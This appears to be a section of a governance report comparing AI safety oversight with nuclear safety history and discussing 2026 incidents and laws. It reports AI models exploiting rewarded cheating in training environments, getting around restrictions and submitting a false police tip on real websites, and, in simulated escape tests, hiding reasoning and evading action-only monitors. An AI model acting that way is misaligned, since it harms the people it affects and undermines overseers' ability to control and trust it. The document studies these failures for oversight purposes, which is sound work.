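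The most damaging criticism is that people choose analogies for their effect. A speaker can frighten an audience about AI by mentioning Chernobyl, or reassure it by mentioning France, which has got most of its electricity from reactors for decades without a comparable disaster. Neither example shows how likely an AI disaster is. To estimate that from history, a researcher would have to list all the technologies with serious known faults and count how many caused a disaster and how many didn't.

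Avoiding analogies is harder than it sounds, because someone who extrapolates from today's trends also assumes that one period will resemble another, and may be less open about it. Comparing AI with several cases, including some that suggest the opposite conclusion, protects against a misleading choice of analogy better than trying to avoid analogies does.

A reactor core and an AI model are very different objects, so reactor physics is no guide to how a model will behave. But the Kurchatov Institute and an AI company are both organisations of people who have deadlines, superiors and a product to defend. Criticism of the comparison therefore applies strongly to predictions about how an AI model will fail, but much less to conclusions about who should inspect it.

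In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) leave out nuclear weapons and compare AI developers with the operators of civil nuclear power stations, which they consider the closest parallel among four industries. They cite research on Japan before Fukushima that found a habit of "strategic overlooking", in which serious problems persisted while the paperwork was correct. They worry that AI companies could repeat this with models they use only internally, where no regulator can see them.

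### Four questions for the warnings of 2026

The questions this report asked of the Soviet warnings work for AI too. Three warnings from 2026 differ enough to be worth separating.

| Question | Training that rewards cheating | Models acting on real systems during tests | Models becoming harder to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the warning specific? | Yes, monitoring tools flagged individual environments | Yes, the records showed what each model did | Partly, since researchers measured a trend but cannot say which accident it might cause |
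| Did it reach someone able to act? | Yes, but some reviewers wrongly dismissed it | Yes, but sometimes months late | Yes, the findings are public |
| Was a remedy available? | Yes, repair or remove the environment | For the enclosure, yes, but only partly for the behaviour | No full substitute for visible reasoning |
| Did anyone restrict operation? | Yes, for about a month | Yes, with pauses and limits on internet access | Too early to judge |

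The dismissed flags are the closest match to the Soviet record. Anthropic's automatic monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers marked the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. NIKIET similarly dismissed the rods' fault in 1984. Unlike NIKIET, Anthropic found its mistake, published it and began tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

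Another case of late detection became public in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that got around restrictions or submitted forms on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. The tip went to a Philadelphia police site in July, and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

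The tip was marked as spam, so the incident was minor compared with a burst fuel channel, but an incident can be a precursor without doing much damage. This one exposed a weakness: a model could act on the outside world without its developer noticing for weeks. Anthropic responded by restricting some types of internet access for models in testing.

Outside reviewers were less confident than the company about what such responses had achieved. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the claim probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and gave less credit to the safeguards and the training. METR called Anthropic's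 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples withheld from the public version made the company's monitoring look weaker.

An assurance that a model is safe because its abilities are limited will weaken as models improve. The RBMK's design documents had a similar problem, since the negative void coefficient they gave was correct only for a new core.

In December the UK AI Security Institute found that monitoring AI models was becoming harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help developers spot a dangerous plan. The institute reported that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated enclosures while a monitor checked only their actions. Recent models got past the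 monitor more often.

The models in these tests had instructions to escape, so the results measure ability and not inclination. They still matter for the fourth question in the table. METR's review means companies will need better safeguards as their models become more capable, and the institute's findings suggest that one of the main safeguards is getting worse. A company that took both seriously would have a reason to hold back a new model until it had another way to monitor that model.

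### Which nuclear remedies does AI have?

California and the European Union have laws on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect from January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also bars them from punishing employees whose job is to manage these risks for reporting a catastrophic danger. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents, and extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Kierans and colleagues explain.

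Both laws define an incident largely by the harm it causes. Most of the events that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests and injured nobody, so the companies may not have had to report them. A similar rule might not have covered the Leningrad accident of 1975 either. Nuclear operators now share reports of near misses because a small failure can reveal the cause of a larger one. AI companies have no general legal duty to do the same.

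OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices match the two laws. OpenAI's separate safety policy covers some practices that the law doesn't require, and the company can change those without asking anyone.

AI companies have also started to give outside reviewers access to their work. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* that in October 2026 it gave six METR staff access much like its own employees'. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The RBMK's designers never faced reviewers like these. But the AI companies invited the reviewers and set the terms, and although the reviewers can publish a warning, they cannot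 make the companies act on it.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation regulators rely on safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. By November the company had introduced safety cases, a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another review before release.

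A safety case protects people only if somebody with no stake in the project can reject it. Three supervisory bodies approved Chernobyl's safety report even though the design broke the safety rules.

That authority is what AI lacks most. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI has applied the policy even when it was inconvenient. *Path to Astra* reports that in September the company decided Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, which required stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that other companies' policies also include commitments to halt development, but these are promises by the companies themselves.

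The EU comes closest to having a regulator that can stop a model. From August 2026, the European Commission is due to be able to enforce the AI Act by making a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market. These powers cover sales more clearly than training or testing, when most of the disclosed incidents occurred. No public body in the United States has a standing power to halt a training run the way a nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor.

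### Too expensive, or too early?

A licensing system for AI could delay useful products, and it would burden small companies more than OpenAI or Google. Excessive caution about reactors probably led to deaths by keeping coal plants running, and excessive caution about AI could similarly delay better medicine.

Kierans and colleagues reply that careful documentation can save developers money by lowering legal risk for responsible companies. They argue that strict record-keeping in aviation software helped innovation by clarifying who was liable for what. They also describe a 1932 American case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio. Few tugboats had one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. The same comparison of cost and expected loss applied to repairing the RBMK.

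The claim that documentation pays for itself is the weaker part of this reply. It comes from mature industries whose customers and insurers already demand evidence of safety, and AI companies may earn more by moving quickly. The tugboat case supports taking a precaution whenever the loss it prevents is large enough, whether or not the precaution is profitable and even if no competitor takes it.

A government can also reduce an industry's costs without reducing the danger. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident. The limit made the business insurable, but an accident could still do more damage than the limit covers.

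The objection that rules are premature is stronger. Engineers could write a precise standard for control rods because they knew how long the absorber had to be, but nobody can write one as precise for a safe AI model. A detailed rule might also lock in a test that soon stops working. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* answers that governments should require the safeguards people already agree on and strengthen them as knowledge improves. OpenAI has an interest in rules it can already meet, but the answer is sound for duties that don't depend on knowing the correct design.

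Such duties include reporting near misses, giving outside inspectors access, and stopping work while somebody investigates. These need far less knowledge than a design standard, and some take very little effort. Once Anthropic decided to search its records in July, it found all three break-ins by the following day.
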